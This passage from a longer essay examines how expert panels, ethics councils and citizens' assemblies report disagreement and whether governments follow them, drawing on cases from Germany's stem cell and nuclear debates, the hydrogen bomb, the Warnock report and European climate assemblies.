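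One was a study commission of members of parliament and outside experts, which the Bundestag had set up in March 2000. Its English summary, *Research in imported human embryonic stem cells*, lists 26 people, including deputy members, who opposed importing the cells. Twelve would tolerate imports under strict conditions, above all that the cells came from lines (stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory) that already existed on a fixed date. Three politicians signed both positions, probably because some opponents saw regulated imports as the lesser evil if a complete ban proved unconstitutional.

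The other was the National Ethics Council, the forerunner of today's German Ethics Council, which Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had founded that year. It backed limited imports by 15 to 10. Its opinion, the Nationaler Ethikrat's *Zum Import menschlicher embryonaler Stammzellen* (2001), shows that this vote combined four positions:

| Position | Members |
|---|---|
| Allow imports, and allow Germany to produce its own lines from surplus embryos | 9 |
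| Allow imports only | 6 |
| Postpone imports while researchers and ethicists examine the alternatives, until the end of 2004 | 6 |
| Postpone imports, and reject them on principle | 4 |

The 15 supporters wanted a three-year trial, with rules on donor consent and review by an ethics committee. They opposed a cut-off date because they thought German demand would be too small to affect how many lines other countries produced, and that a date would deny German researchers the benefit of later advances.

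On 30 January 2002 the Bundestag chose between three motions on stem cell imports, and members voted without regard to party. In the first round, 263 supported a ban, 226 supported imports under strict conditions and 106 supported freer imports. Since no motion had a majority, the one with the fewest votes was dropped. Conditional imports then beat the ban by 340 votes to 265. If the largest group in the first round had won, Germany would have banned imports. In April the Bundestag passed the Stem Cell Act by 360 votes to 190, as Lapka reported. The act limited imports to lines produced before 1 January 2002.

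Counting recommendations could easily give the wrong idea of who had influence. Parliament allowed imports, as the Ethics Council's majority wished, but with the cut-off date that the majority had rejected. The result was closest to the position of the study commission's minority. That minority included the commission's chair, Margot von Renesse, who sponsored the winning motion, so she may have brought the idea to parliament as a politician rather than as an adviser.

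### What parliament did with the disagreement

Bogner and Menz found that members of the Bundestag cited the existence of the two reports more than their content, and took the experts' disagreement as a reason to decide for themselves. In the minutes, for example, Ulrike Flach, who sponsored the motion for freer imports, noted that both bodies had made recommendations but said that the decision "belongs in the hands of parliament". Von Renesse said that legislators, not scientists, would decide the cut-off date.

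Citing a report without discussing it looks like symbolic use. But members also needed to know about the split, because it showed that well-informed people who had studied the question for months had not found an answer that everyone had to accept. No member could then credibly claim to be voting as the experts advised. If both bodies had unanimously supported imports, the 265 members who voted for a ban would have had to justify their votes more fully.

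The reports may also have had more influence than the citations suggest. Several speakers had sat on the study commission, and politicians often use an argument without saying where they read it. Flach openly relied on the content of one proposal, but it came from the German Research Foundation, whose researchers wanted to do the work.

Publishing a minority position can also protect a council's reputation. Chancellor Schröder favoured restricted stem cell imports and warned before the vote that research would otherwise go ahead "following strictly economic interests" in places with fewer ethical concerns, according to CORDIS's *Busquin welcomes the German parliament's decision to authorise stem cell imports*. Stafford's *German ethics council under fire* reports that in 2005 opposition politicians called the National Ethics Council superfluous and accused it of promoting the chancellor's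 views. The majority had agreed with Schröder on the main question, but ten of the 25 members had publicly disagreed, which makes it hard to believe that the council simply spoke for him.

The recorded disagreements were useful again a few years later. Opponents of imports on the study commission had warned that scientists would soon demand better stem cell lines. One of them, René Röspel, told the Bundestag in 2002 that a "no, but" was really a "yes, but later". In April 2008 parliament moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007, by 346 votes to 228 with six abstentions. The Bundestag's *Namentliche Abstimmung Nr. 3* (2008) lists Röspel as the bill's first sponsor and Ilse Aigner as the second, although both had voted for a ban six years earlier. The 2001 reports showed that both critics and supporters of imports had expected trouble with a fixed date, and a single agreed text might well have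 left those warnings out.

Disagreement served a less attractive purpose in Austria, the other country that Bogner and Menz studied. Its commission also split over stem cells, despite being told to seek consensus. Austrian law did not regulate imported cell lines, and the issue came up largely when the government had to take a position on European Union research funding. Politicians tended to present expert opinion as if it matched their existing aims, and a divided commission made this easier because they could cite whichever members agreed with them. Using experts this way made a moral question look less political than it was, whereas the German split had returned the question to parliament.

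### Should advisers offer options or a recommendation?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. gave the best-known defence of offering options in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In one example, a visitor asks a local where to eat. An "issue advocate" argues for one restaurant, while an "honest broker" describes what is available so that the visitor can choose according to taste and budget. In politics, an honest broker tries to widen, or at least clarify, the range of choices that decision-makers can see, and an advocate tries to narrow it.

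Pielke does not think every adviser should behave this way. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so an expert who knows where it is heading can settle what to do. On abortion, people want different things, and more evidence will not bring them to agree. Honest brokers are most useful where values conflict or the facts are uncertain, and both were true of the stem cell debate. Pielke also objects to advocates who claim that science alone requires the policy they prefer, because this hides a choice that the public is entitled to make.

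But a list of options is not neutral either, because somebody has to decide which options are realistic, and readers tend to favour whatever lies in the middle. An honest broker can reduce this bias by including proposals the council dislikes. The National Ethics Council did this to some extent when it printed the case for rejecting imports on principle, which only four members supported.

One argument for a single recommendation is that legislators have little time, and many will not get through four options with their conditions. A clear recommendation gives them something to accept or reject, and if they reject it, the public can ask why. A range of expert opinions, as the Austrian case showed, lets a government claim support for almost anything. Reporting disagreements can also create false balance. If 24 members think a reactor design is unsafe and one thinks it is safe, giving both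 views equal space would mislead readers about the evidence.

The choice also affects how hard the members work. People who know they must agree have to listen to each other, and may invent a solution that none of them had in mind at the start. Von Renesse claimed this happened with the winning motion in the Bundestag, which she described as an understanding between its sponsors, not a compromise in which each side had to accept something unbearable.

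Bogner argues in *What Expertise Does Politics Need in Times of Crisis?*, written after two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, that disagreement among experts shows politicians what is at stake and how much room they have to act, provided that an institution coordinates it and the experts give good reasons. This condition is sensible because when experts contradict each other in television interviews, a minister has to guess whether they disagree about the facts, the methods or what matters most. A council can make them answer the same question and work out where they disagree.

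A council can therefore speak with one voice in some parts of a report and set out its disagreements in others. Where members agree on the facts, the council should say so once and clearly. Where they disagree about what is worth protecting, listing the options and the reasons for each is more useful than a majority recommendation, which depends heavily on who was appointed. The National Ethics Council came close to this. All 25 members agreed that nobody may use early embryos for whatever purpose they like, and that economic arguments must not count if ethics and the constitution forbid the research.

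### When does agreement tell us something?

On a factual question, agreement among experts is evidence, but its strength depends on how they reached it. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that 15 scientists answer a yes-or-no question about whether a safety test works. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least eight of them are:

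P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15 − k), for k from 8 to 15, ≈ 0.95

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15 members. So the group is right about 95 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that half the time all 15 simply copy one source, such as a famous paper or a forceful colleague, which is also right 70 per cent of the time. On those occasions the panel is no better than one person:

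P(majority right) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 ≈ 0.82

Split votes on this panel are more reliable on average than unanimous ones, but an outsider who sees only the votes would assume the opposite. Fifteen independent members would all give the right answer only about once in 200 votes, so almost every unanimous vote comes from copying, and unanimous votes are right only about 70 per cent of the time. A split vote can come only from independent judgement, and its majority is right about 95 per cent of the time on average, although a vote of eight to seven is no more reliable than a single member's opinion.

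Real panels are less extreme, and discussion can improve a group's judgement by bringing out evidence that only one member knew. But the example shows why a legislature should ask how a panel reached agreement. A council can help by having members write down their answers before they talk and publishing how much those answers changed. A unanimity rule makes the problem worse, because a council that never reports a split will look unanimous whether or not its members were convinced. Laws that made "broad scientific consensus" a condition for building more powerful AI would face the same difficulty, since it is easier to count signatures than to find out how many signatories reached their view independently.

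The calculation also requires each member to be right more than half the time. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken theory, the majority would be right only about 21 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer. Nobody can say how often the members of an ethics council are right about the moral status of an embryo, so the vote of 15 to 10 cannot be turned into a probability.

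### Minority opinions and levels of confidence

A council can publish a minority opinion when some members reject its conclusion. The Nationaler Ethikrat's *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (2007) went further and printed three rival opinions, along with a supplementary statement. One opinion favoured amending the Stem Cell Act, another favoured reviewing the Act but opposed moving the cut-off date, and the third favoured moving it. Readers can compare each group's reasons directly, but they have to do more of the weighing themselves.

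Readers need to know how many members support each opinion, since one dissenter can write as many pages as ten. The study commission listed the supporters of each argument by name, so readers could see which politicians and outside experts had signed, while the National Ethics Council's 2001 opinion gave only totals. Publishing names makes conflicts of interest easier to spot, but it may discourage members from disagreeing with whoever will decide on their reappointment.

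Minority opinions work well when members disagree about values. When members agree on a factual conclusion but are not certain of it, they can instead say how likely they think it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for this, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent.

Readers often misunderstand phrases such as "very likely". David Budescu, Han-Hui Por, Stephen Broomell and Michael Smithson tested the IPCC's probability phrases on members of the public in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). People generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Their answers matched the official scale better when the sentence gave the numbers next to the words. A council that writes "very likely (more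 than 90 per cent)" avoids much of the confusion with little extra effort.

Advisers may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, covering subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The experiments mostly used factual statistics, so people could react differently to a range for the risk of a catastrophe.

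A panel can hide a disagreement even when it reports a precise number. Suppose Congress has decided to accept no more than a 0.5 per cent chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. Five of its ten advisers put the chance at 0.1 per cent and five at 1.9 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, which none of them believes. If the panel reported only the average, Congress would stop the model without learning that half its advisers thought the risk was well below the limit.

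## Have governments and parliaments followed scientists and ethics councils?

Clear and nearly unanimous advice may not change a decision, and advice may also match a decision the government had already made. The cases below, from 1949 to 2022, include examples of both.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several American scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen, and might release up to a thousand times as much energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its panel of outside scientists whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the panel, and eight of its nine members met in Washington at the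 end of October.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) agreed unanimously that an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb would be wrong at that moment. Six of the eight members went further and wrote that the bomb "should never be produced", though people often remember the committee as opposing only a crash programme. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, would have made American restraint depend on a Soviet pledge. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, when a lawyer asked Oppenheimer at a 1954 hearing whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, he replied, "No. It opposed the program."

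The panel gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, so doubts about feasibility were not its main objection. Its members thought that the bomb would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that the United States could already retaliate with atomic bombs. One member, Lee DuBridge, later put numbers on the second point. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy:

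area ∝ energy^(2/3), so 1,000 times the energy destroys 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area

No realistic target was that large, and DuBridge reckoned that 30 atomic bombs could do the same job. Each Super would use materials that could make about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super would be only two to three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

The panel's scientific expertise gave it no special authority when it predicted that building the bomb would not deter the Soviet Union, or when it judged what a country may threaten to do to foreign cities. The members' views were also less settled than their report suggests. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that the panel had supported slower work on the bomb since 1947. Nine days before he signed the report, Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon.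 He later credited much of his change of mind to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who objected on moral grounds.

Truman had many other advisers. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for the bomb. Karl Compton, who chaired the Defense Department's research board, wrote to Truman that the Soviets could not be trusted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. Three of the five commissioners who ran the Atomic Energy Commission opposed the bomb, and the other two were willing to build it if secret talks with the Soviet Union failed.

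The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) told Truman that he needed to decide soon because Congress was about to act. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme, had visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned enthusiastic. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, disputed the panel's moral argument by asking Truman what difference it made whether one Super or 143 atomic bombs burned the same thousand square miles. In January 1950 he warned that a member might speak out in Congress unless the president approved the project.

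Secrecy also put the panel at a disadvantage. The panel had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. But after a senator mentioned the bomb on television in November, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. Other scientists could still speak publicly, and some prominent ones, including the chemist Harold Urey, argued for the bomb.

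Truman sought a recommendation from the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb. They met twice, and on 31 January 1950 they advised him to go ahead, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Truman approved within seven minutes. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he directed the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In March he secretly approved preparations for production, before anyone had shown that the bomb would work.

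The panel's advice may have delayed the decision by a few weeks, but there is little sign that it did more. Galison and Bernstein consider the outcome "virtually inevitable", given Truman's inclinations, his concern about public opinion and his respect for Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Some of the scientists blamed secrecy for their defeat, and the polls partly support them. Americans backed building the bomb by 73 per cent to 18, but they were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March 68 per cent wanted to try. An open debate might therefore have helped Fermi and Rabi's conditional proposal more than the majority's outright refusal.

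In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later concluded that the panel had been basically correct. Even if he was right, Truman could not have known it in 1950, when well-qualified scientists were telling him the opposite.

### The Warnock report and the 14-day limit

Britain's best-known case began in 1978 with the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Researchers could now study living human embryos outside the body. In July 1982 the government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, the inquiry's task was to consider the social, ethical and legal implications of such developments and recommend safeguards.

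The *Warnock Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended that Parliament allow embryo research only under licence from a new authority with a lay chair. It also recommended making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The committee asked how it is right to treat an embryo and deliberately avoided ruling on when a person begins to exist.

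The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak forms at about day 15. This structure marks the start of an individual's development, after which the embryo can no longer become twins. But the committee conceded that no single stage of development matters more than the others, and said that it needed a precise limit "to allay public anxiety". Several biological stages could have served as the limit, so choosing one was a moral and political decision. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins. People who cared only about whether an embryo could feel pain could have accepted a limit of about three weeks.

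Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos. Four others would have allowed it only on embryos left over from fertility treatment, so the recommendation to permit creating embryos for research passed nine to seven. The committee had consulted about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that nobody published this evidence or explained how it had affected the recommendations.

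Parliament was hostile at first. Most speakers in the debates of autumn 1984 opposed embryo research, and some opponents found support in the report. Hansard records a petition in which more than 250 residents of the Margate area welcomed the report's statement that the embryo's status should be "enshrined in legislation". In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned creating or using embryos for anything except helping a particular woman to become pregnant. The bill failed only because it was a private member's bill and ran out of parliamentary time.

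If Parliament had settled the matter that spring, it would probably have rejected the committee's main recommendation. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how researchers used the delay. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in March 1985, so the system Warnock wanted was partly working before it became law. Scientists, patients and medical charities also formed a campaign group, Progress.

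The campaigners increasingly emphasised preimplantation genetic diagnosis, testing embryos for inherited disease before placing one in the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 per cent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. By 1988, a Progress briefing for members of Parliament had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on "preventing handicap". Powell himself approved of the tests, which lost him some allies, and challenged scientists to prove they needed embryo research to develop them.

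In April 1990, a London team announced the first pregnancies after such testing. Days later, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act adopted the 14-day limit and created a licensing authority.

Hammond Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence*, describes the Warnock report as the basis of the legislation, and the report certainly supplied the design. But members of Parliament did not simply defer to it, because they had the same report in 1985 and voted the other way. The campaign and the new medical technique seem to have changed more minds. Theodosiou and Johnson may overstate the campaign's importance, since Martin Johnson was one of its organisers, but the votes support their account. The committee gave the campaign a moderate position to defend. Without the limit, supporters of research would have had to ask Parliament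 to trust scientists to regulate themselves.

The limit also hardly restricted scientists at first. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that keeping embryos alive in a laboratory was still difficult when a board in the United States first proposed 14 days, in 1979. Laboratories have since come close to the limit, and in 2024 the British licensing authority recommended that Parliament extend it to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. In Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, Warnock had named the authority and the 14-day rule as the two best things her committee had done.

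### Mitochondrial donation

British legislators came closer to deferring to experts when they considered mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause serious, incurable disease. Researchers at Newcastle University wanted to move the parents' nuclear DNA into another woman's egg with healthy mitochondria, or into an embryo made from such an egg. The child would carry DNA from three people, and daughters could pass the change to later generations.

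*Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) traces the decision over 17 years. Official reports in 1998 and 2000 supported research on the disease, and the licensing authority approved the Newcastle experiments in 2005. In 2008 Parliament gave itself the power to permit treatment later through regulations, without another act. In 2011 the health secretary asked the authority to collect expert views on safety. Its panel reported that April, and again in 2013 and 2014 as new experiments on monkeys and on human eggs and embryos appeared.

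The Nuffield Council on Bioethics examined the ethics of mitochondrial donation, and the licensing authority consulted the public. *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation* describes workshops in which participants learned about the technique at one meeting and debated it at another. The authority told ministers that the public generally supported the treatment, although some people had strong ethical concerns. After a further consultation on draft regulations, the Commons approved them on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords later approved them by 280 to 48.

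Craven and colleagues, who belong to the Newcastle team that developed the treatment, wrote their history to answer critics who said Parliament had rushed. The dates support them on that point, but their account makes the advice seem a little firmer than it was. They write that the Nuffield Council supported clinical use, whereas *The ethical challenges of the clinical introduction of mitochondrial replacement techniques* describes both the council and the authority as supporting further research into safety and effectiveness. The safety panel found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, which is weaker than evidence that it was safe. Only births could provide that evidence, and the Newcastle team reported the first eight in 2025.

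Years of consultation did not ensure that everyone affected was heard. *Rendered invisible?*, which reviewed the main British policy documents, argues that the women who would provide the eggs were largely missing from the debate. *Sharpening the cutting edge* objects to the term "mitochondrial donation" because it understates the donor's contribution. She gives a whole egg, which requires hormone treatment and a medical procedure.

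Parliament followed its advisers so closely here partly because, by 2015, they had a fairly narrow question left to answer. Parliament had permitted embryo research in 1990 and accepted in 2008 that it might one day allow this treatment. The remaining question was largely whether the evidence of safety was good enough, and few members could judge an experiment on human eggs for themselves. Members could also vote yes without approving any particular patient's treatment, because the authority would consider applications case by case. The treatment was likely to benefit families with sick children, and although opponents had moral objections, no industry or government department stood to lose.

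Many members who voted yes had probably favoured the treatment for years, so they deferred to the panel less than the size of the majority suggests. Members relied on the panel mainly for facts about safety. On the moral question, they could draw on two decades of argument, and 128 members voted no.

### Germany's nuclear exit

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its 17 members included churchmen, social scientists, a trade union leader and the head of a chemical company. After about eight weeks, it reported on 30 May that Germany could and should give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79, with eight abstentions, to close the last reactors by the end of 2022.

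The government had already made most of this choice, so the exit is weaker evidence of the ethics commission's influence than it appears. An earlier coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had legislated for a nuclear exit in 2002, on a schedule that would have ended around 2022. Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, by 12 years on average. Within days of the accident, and before the commission first met, it suspended that extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. Two weeks after the accident, Merkel's party also lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens then led the government. The coalition parties agreed on the 2022 date in the early hours of 30 May, before the commission had formally presented its report.

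The government's technical advice was less definite. In May its Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power cuts, although some older ones were poorly protected against aircraft crashes. These findings gave no clear technical reason to close every reactor. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the remaining risk, and engineers could not decide for her how much of that risk to accept.

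The ethics commission made a useful argument for an exit. Some members rejected nuclear power outright because a disaster could have no limit in space or time. Others thought its risks should be weighed against those of coal and other sources. Both groups supported an exit because they believed Germany could replace nuclear power with safer energy. Their agreement may have made it easier for conservatives to vote for a policy they had opposed a few months earlier. But the Social Democrats, the Greens and the chancellor all favoured an exit, so it is hard to believe that the Bundestag would have kept the reactors without the commission. Although the commission's advice was largely followed, it probably had almost no effect on the main decision.

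### Compulsory Covid vaccination

A decade later the Bundestag rejected a measure that most members of the German Ethics Council supported. In early December 2021, while Germany was deciding whether to require health and care workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19, the federal and state governments asked the council whether to extend the requirement to other people. In the council's answer of 22 December, 20 of the 24 members who voted supported an extension and four opposed it. Of the 20 supporters, 13 wanted to include all adults and seven wanted to include only people at particular risk, such as the elderly.

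Chancellor Olaf Scholz favoured compulsory vaccination for all adults, but his coalition was divided and left the matter to groups of members of the Bundestag. Supporters of the general duty could not find a majority, so they joined a group with a more cautious plan and proposed compulsory vaccination from the age of 60. On 7 April 2022 the Bundestag rejected this compromise by 378 votes to 296, with nine abstentions.

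The final bill was closer to the position of the council's seven members than to that of the 13, so parliament rejected even the more limited version of the council's recommendation. The evidence had also changed since December, when the council wrote and the Omicron variant was only beginning to spread in Germany. By April it was clear that Omicron usually caused milder illness and that vaccinated people often caught it anyway, which weakened the argument that vaccination protected others. The council had made its recommendation conditional on the evidence available in December, so a member of parliament who agreed with it then could reasonably have voted no in April.

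Party politics mattered too. The conservative opposition had its own proposal and refused to help a divided government, which the council could not have prevented with a better report.

### The record of American commissions

Schwartz finds that only two reports by American bioethics commissions had an "indisputably transformative" effect on public policy. One was the Belmont Report on research with human subjects. It followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, so officials were already under pressure to act. The law that created the commission also required the health secretary to respond to its recommendations by a deadline and to publish reasons for rejecting any, a rule that few other councils have had.

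The other was a 1981 report on the definition of death. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the whole brain had stopped working, and the law in many states did not make clear whether that patient was dead. The commission endorsed a short model law that recognised the loss of all brain function as death. Brian and Cook-Deegan report that every state adopted a statute modelled on the report. The commission had given state legislators a text to copy, so they did not have to turn a long ethical discussion into legal language.

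Brian and Cook-Deegan add a third success. In 1980 Protestant, Jewish and Catholic leaders wrote to President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering, and he passed their concerns to his commission. Its 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, led to a House hearing and helped the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration decide how to review the first human gene therapy proposals. These agencies already had scientists, budgets and applications to consider, so they could use the advice without waiting for a new law.

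The same commission also studied access to health care, but its members disagreed, and the issue remained in dispute decades later. Some commissions served mainly to let an argument cool down or to educate the public. The two most recent, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, valued public deliberation above changes in policy. Brian and Cook-Deegan consider these purposes legitimate. They may be right, but such purposes make failure hard to detect, because a commission that changed no policy can always say it informed the debate.

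Even when a government accepts part of a panel's advice, that advice may have little effect. President Clinton accepted some of the 1994 embryo research panel's advice but rejected its proposal to let scientists create embryos for some studies, the question that had split Warnock's committee nine to seven. From 1996 Congress barred federal funding for any research that destroyed embryos, which left much of the advice Clinton had accepted with no practical use.

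Schwartz notes that governments often ignore or reject the advice of commissions that work independently of officials. Advisers who worked closely with officials might give more usable advice, but outsiders would have less reason to trust it.

### When advice is followed

The successful cases suggest that it helps to answer a narrow question. States could adopt a definition of death without reforming their hospitals, whereas a commission on access to health care asked for changes to a large part of the economy. But Truman's advisers also had a narrow question, and they lost because the armed forces, Congress's joint committee and the secretary of state opposed them.

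A regulator makes advice easier to accept, because legislators can approve a principle and leave the hard cases to the regulator. In Britain, the licensing authority also kept the subject under consideration between votes. It commissioned the reviews that led to the 2015 decision, and it had a practical reason to want an answer because it would receive the applications. This may also be a weakness, because it gives one body a lot of influence over the evidence, the advice to ministers and the licences.

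Delay helped the embryo researchers. In five years, the Commons went from a majority of 172 for Powell's ban to a majority of 171 for research. But delay can also work against advisers. In Germany, the case for compulsory vaccination weakened in less than four months.

These conditions come from a handful of famous cases, which are a biased sample. The national ethics committees in the 2018 survey together issued very roughly 170 reports a year. Historians write about the few that led to a landmark law or a dramatic refusal, and rarely about reports that ministries ignored or technical recommendations that officials quietly adopted. The famous cases therefore do not show how often governments follow advice in general.

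They may also mislead us about why governments do so. If we look only at successes, we may find that most concerned narrow questions, but we cannot tell how many equally narrow reports had no effect. In 1979, for example, an American board answered much the same question as Warnock's committee and proposed the same 14-day limit. The health department did not act on the report and let the board lapse in 1980. Because federal rules required the board's approval for IVF research, the government funded none for more than a decade.

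A fairer test would be to review every report that one council published over ten or twenty years and ask whether policy would have been different without each one, the question Pfeffer asked about Berlin's climate assembly. For most ethics councils, this would mean reading a few dozen reports and interviewing the officials who received them.

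## Have governments and parliaments followed citizens' assemblies?

Pfeffer and eight colleagues examined 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies that met in western Europe between 2019 and 2022. They found good evidence that 51 of these, about one in ten, had changed a political decision. Forty-eight of the 51 came from a single assembly in France.

### Six climate assemblies

The researchers worked out what each government was already doing or planning when its assembly began, and then what had changed one to three years after it ended. They used 410 documents, mostly laws, strategies and official replies to the assemblies, and questioned 76 people with inside knowledge, such as the civil servants who had handled the recommendations. Two coders then assessed every recommendation.

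The assemblies were bolder than the governments. Of the 488 recommendations, 328 (67 per cent) went further than existing policy, 132 roughly matched it, and only one was weaker. The question members were asked may explain part of this. When asked how to solve the climate crisis, members who dislike a measure will probably leave it out rather than propose a milder version. The French members, for example, left out a carbon tax. A Finnish citizens' jury, which had to judge measures the government had drafted, was less ambitious.

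Few of these ambitious proposals changed what governments did:

| Assembly | Who set it up | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–2020 | Government | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | City government, after a citizens' initiative | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | Government, after a citizens' initiative | 1 (1%) |
| Scotland, 2020–2021 | Parliament and government | 0 |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Six parliamentary committees | 0 |
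| Germany, 2021 | A civil society group | 0 |

The evidence on another 62 recommendations was too thin or contradictory to classify them. Even if all 62 had an effect, the total would be 113 out of 488, or 23 per cent. Slower effects could raise the figure further. The researchers had no obvious bias against assemblies, and Pfeffer has ties to Klimamitbestimmung, a German association that promotes public participation in climate policy.

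Most of the 51 successful recommendations added to a policy already under way or sped it up. Seven helped to break a deadlock, and eight introduced an idea that officials had not seriously considered. None led a government to drop a plan or reverse its position. The clearest success was a French proposal to limit building on undeveloped land. The resulting law requires France to halve the rate at which it uses up such land, and to reduce the net rate to zero by 2050. Insiders said the proposal had strengthened the government against mayors and businesses, and one thought it had moved the debate forward by ten years.

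France differed from the other cases mainly in how much its president had staked on the assembly. Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax, and promised to put its proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a parliamentary vote, or to enact them by decree (Duvic-Paoli, 2022, *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies*). Lawyers helped the members draft proposals that officials could turn into legislation, and Macron told the government to draft a law based on them. In the other cases, nobody with enough power had committed to acting. In Austria, the conservatives in the governing coalition came to see the assembly as a project of their Green partners. In Scotland, some people in government felt that parliament had imposed the assembly on them, and the assembly's sophisticated design did not help.

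One successful case cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. France had the promise, the legal help, the intense press coverage and the recent riots all at the same time, and a government that copied only one of them might get a very different result.

### Two counts of the French climate convention

Macron soon weakened his promise. In June 2020 he accepted 146 of the convention's 149 proposals and refused three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a levy on dividends. The government then diluted many of the others. The members had wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, so the ban affected only a few routes. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

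In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, published in June 2021, Courant presented the convention as a warning against promises that a state cannot keep. According to an early tally in a repost of the essay, *What went wrong with the French climate convention*, the government accepted 10 per cent of the proposals, modified 37 per cent and rejected 53 per cent.

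The record looks better over a longer period. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations and another 51 per cent in a modified form. The government responded more to detailed proposals than to vague ones, and it preferred incentives to regulation. On home insulation, for example, the convention wanted to oblige owners to renovate, but the government offered them larger subsidies instead.

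Averchenkova and colleagues measured uptake, which they put at 71 per cent, whereas Pfeffer's 33 per cent included only the proposals that had changed a decision. If the 71 per cent applies to all 149 proposals, about 106 of them ended up in policy in some form, and at most 48 of those can be shown to have done so because of the convention. The rest may have matched existing plans, or the evidence may have been too weak to tell whether the convention made a difference. Some may also have become policy after Pfeffer's team stopped looking.

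Both studies suggest that the convention achieved more than it is usually given credit for. Pfeffer argues that the public outcry over diluted proposals put useful pressure on ministers, but also convinced people that the convention had failed. A government that promises to adopt all of an assembly's ideas and then adopts a third of them may face more criticism than one that quietly ignores the assembly.

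### Which proposals survive?

Even in France, most recommendations changed nothing. One insider told Pfeffer's team that a proposal's fate "solely depended on whether the opposition was sufficiently violent". The team's interviews can suggest such explanations, but testing them requires a larger sample.

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed proposals from 39 local participation processes in three Spanish regions. These were participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations, so they resembled citizens' assemblies only loosely. Among the proposals whose outcome the researchers could reliably establish, town halls had carried out 36 per cent in full and 32 per cent in part or in a modified form, and had rejected 32 per cent.

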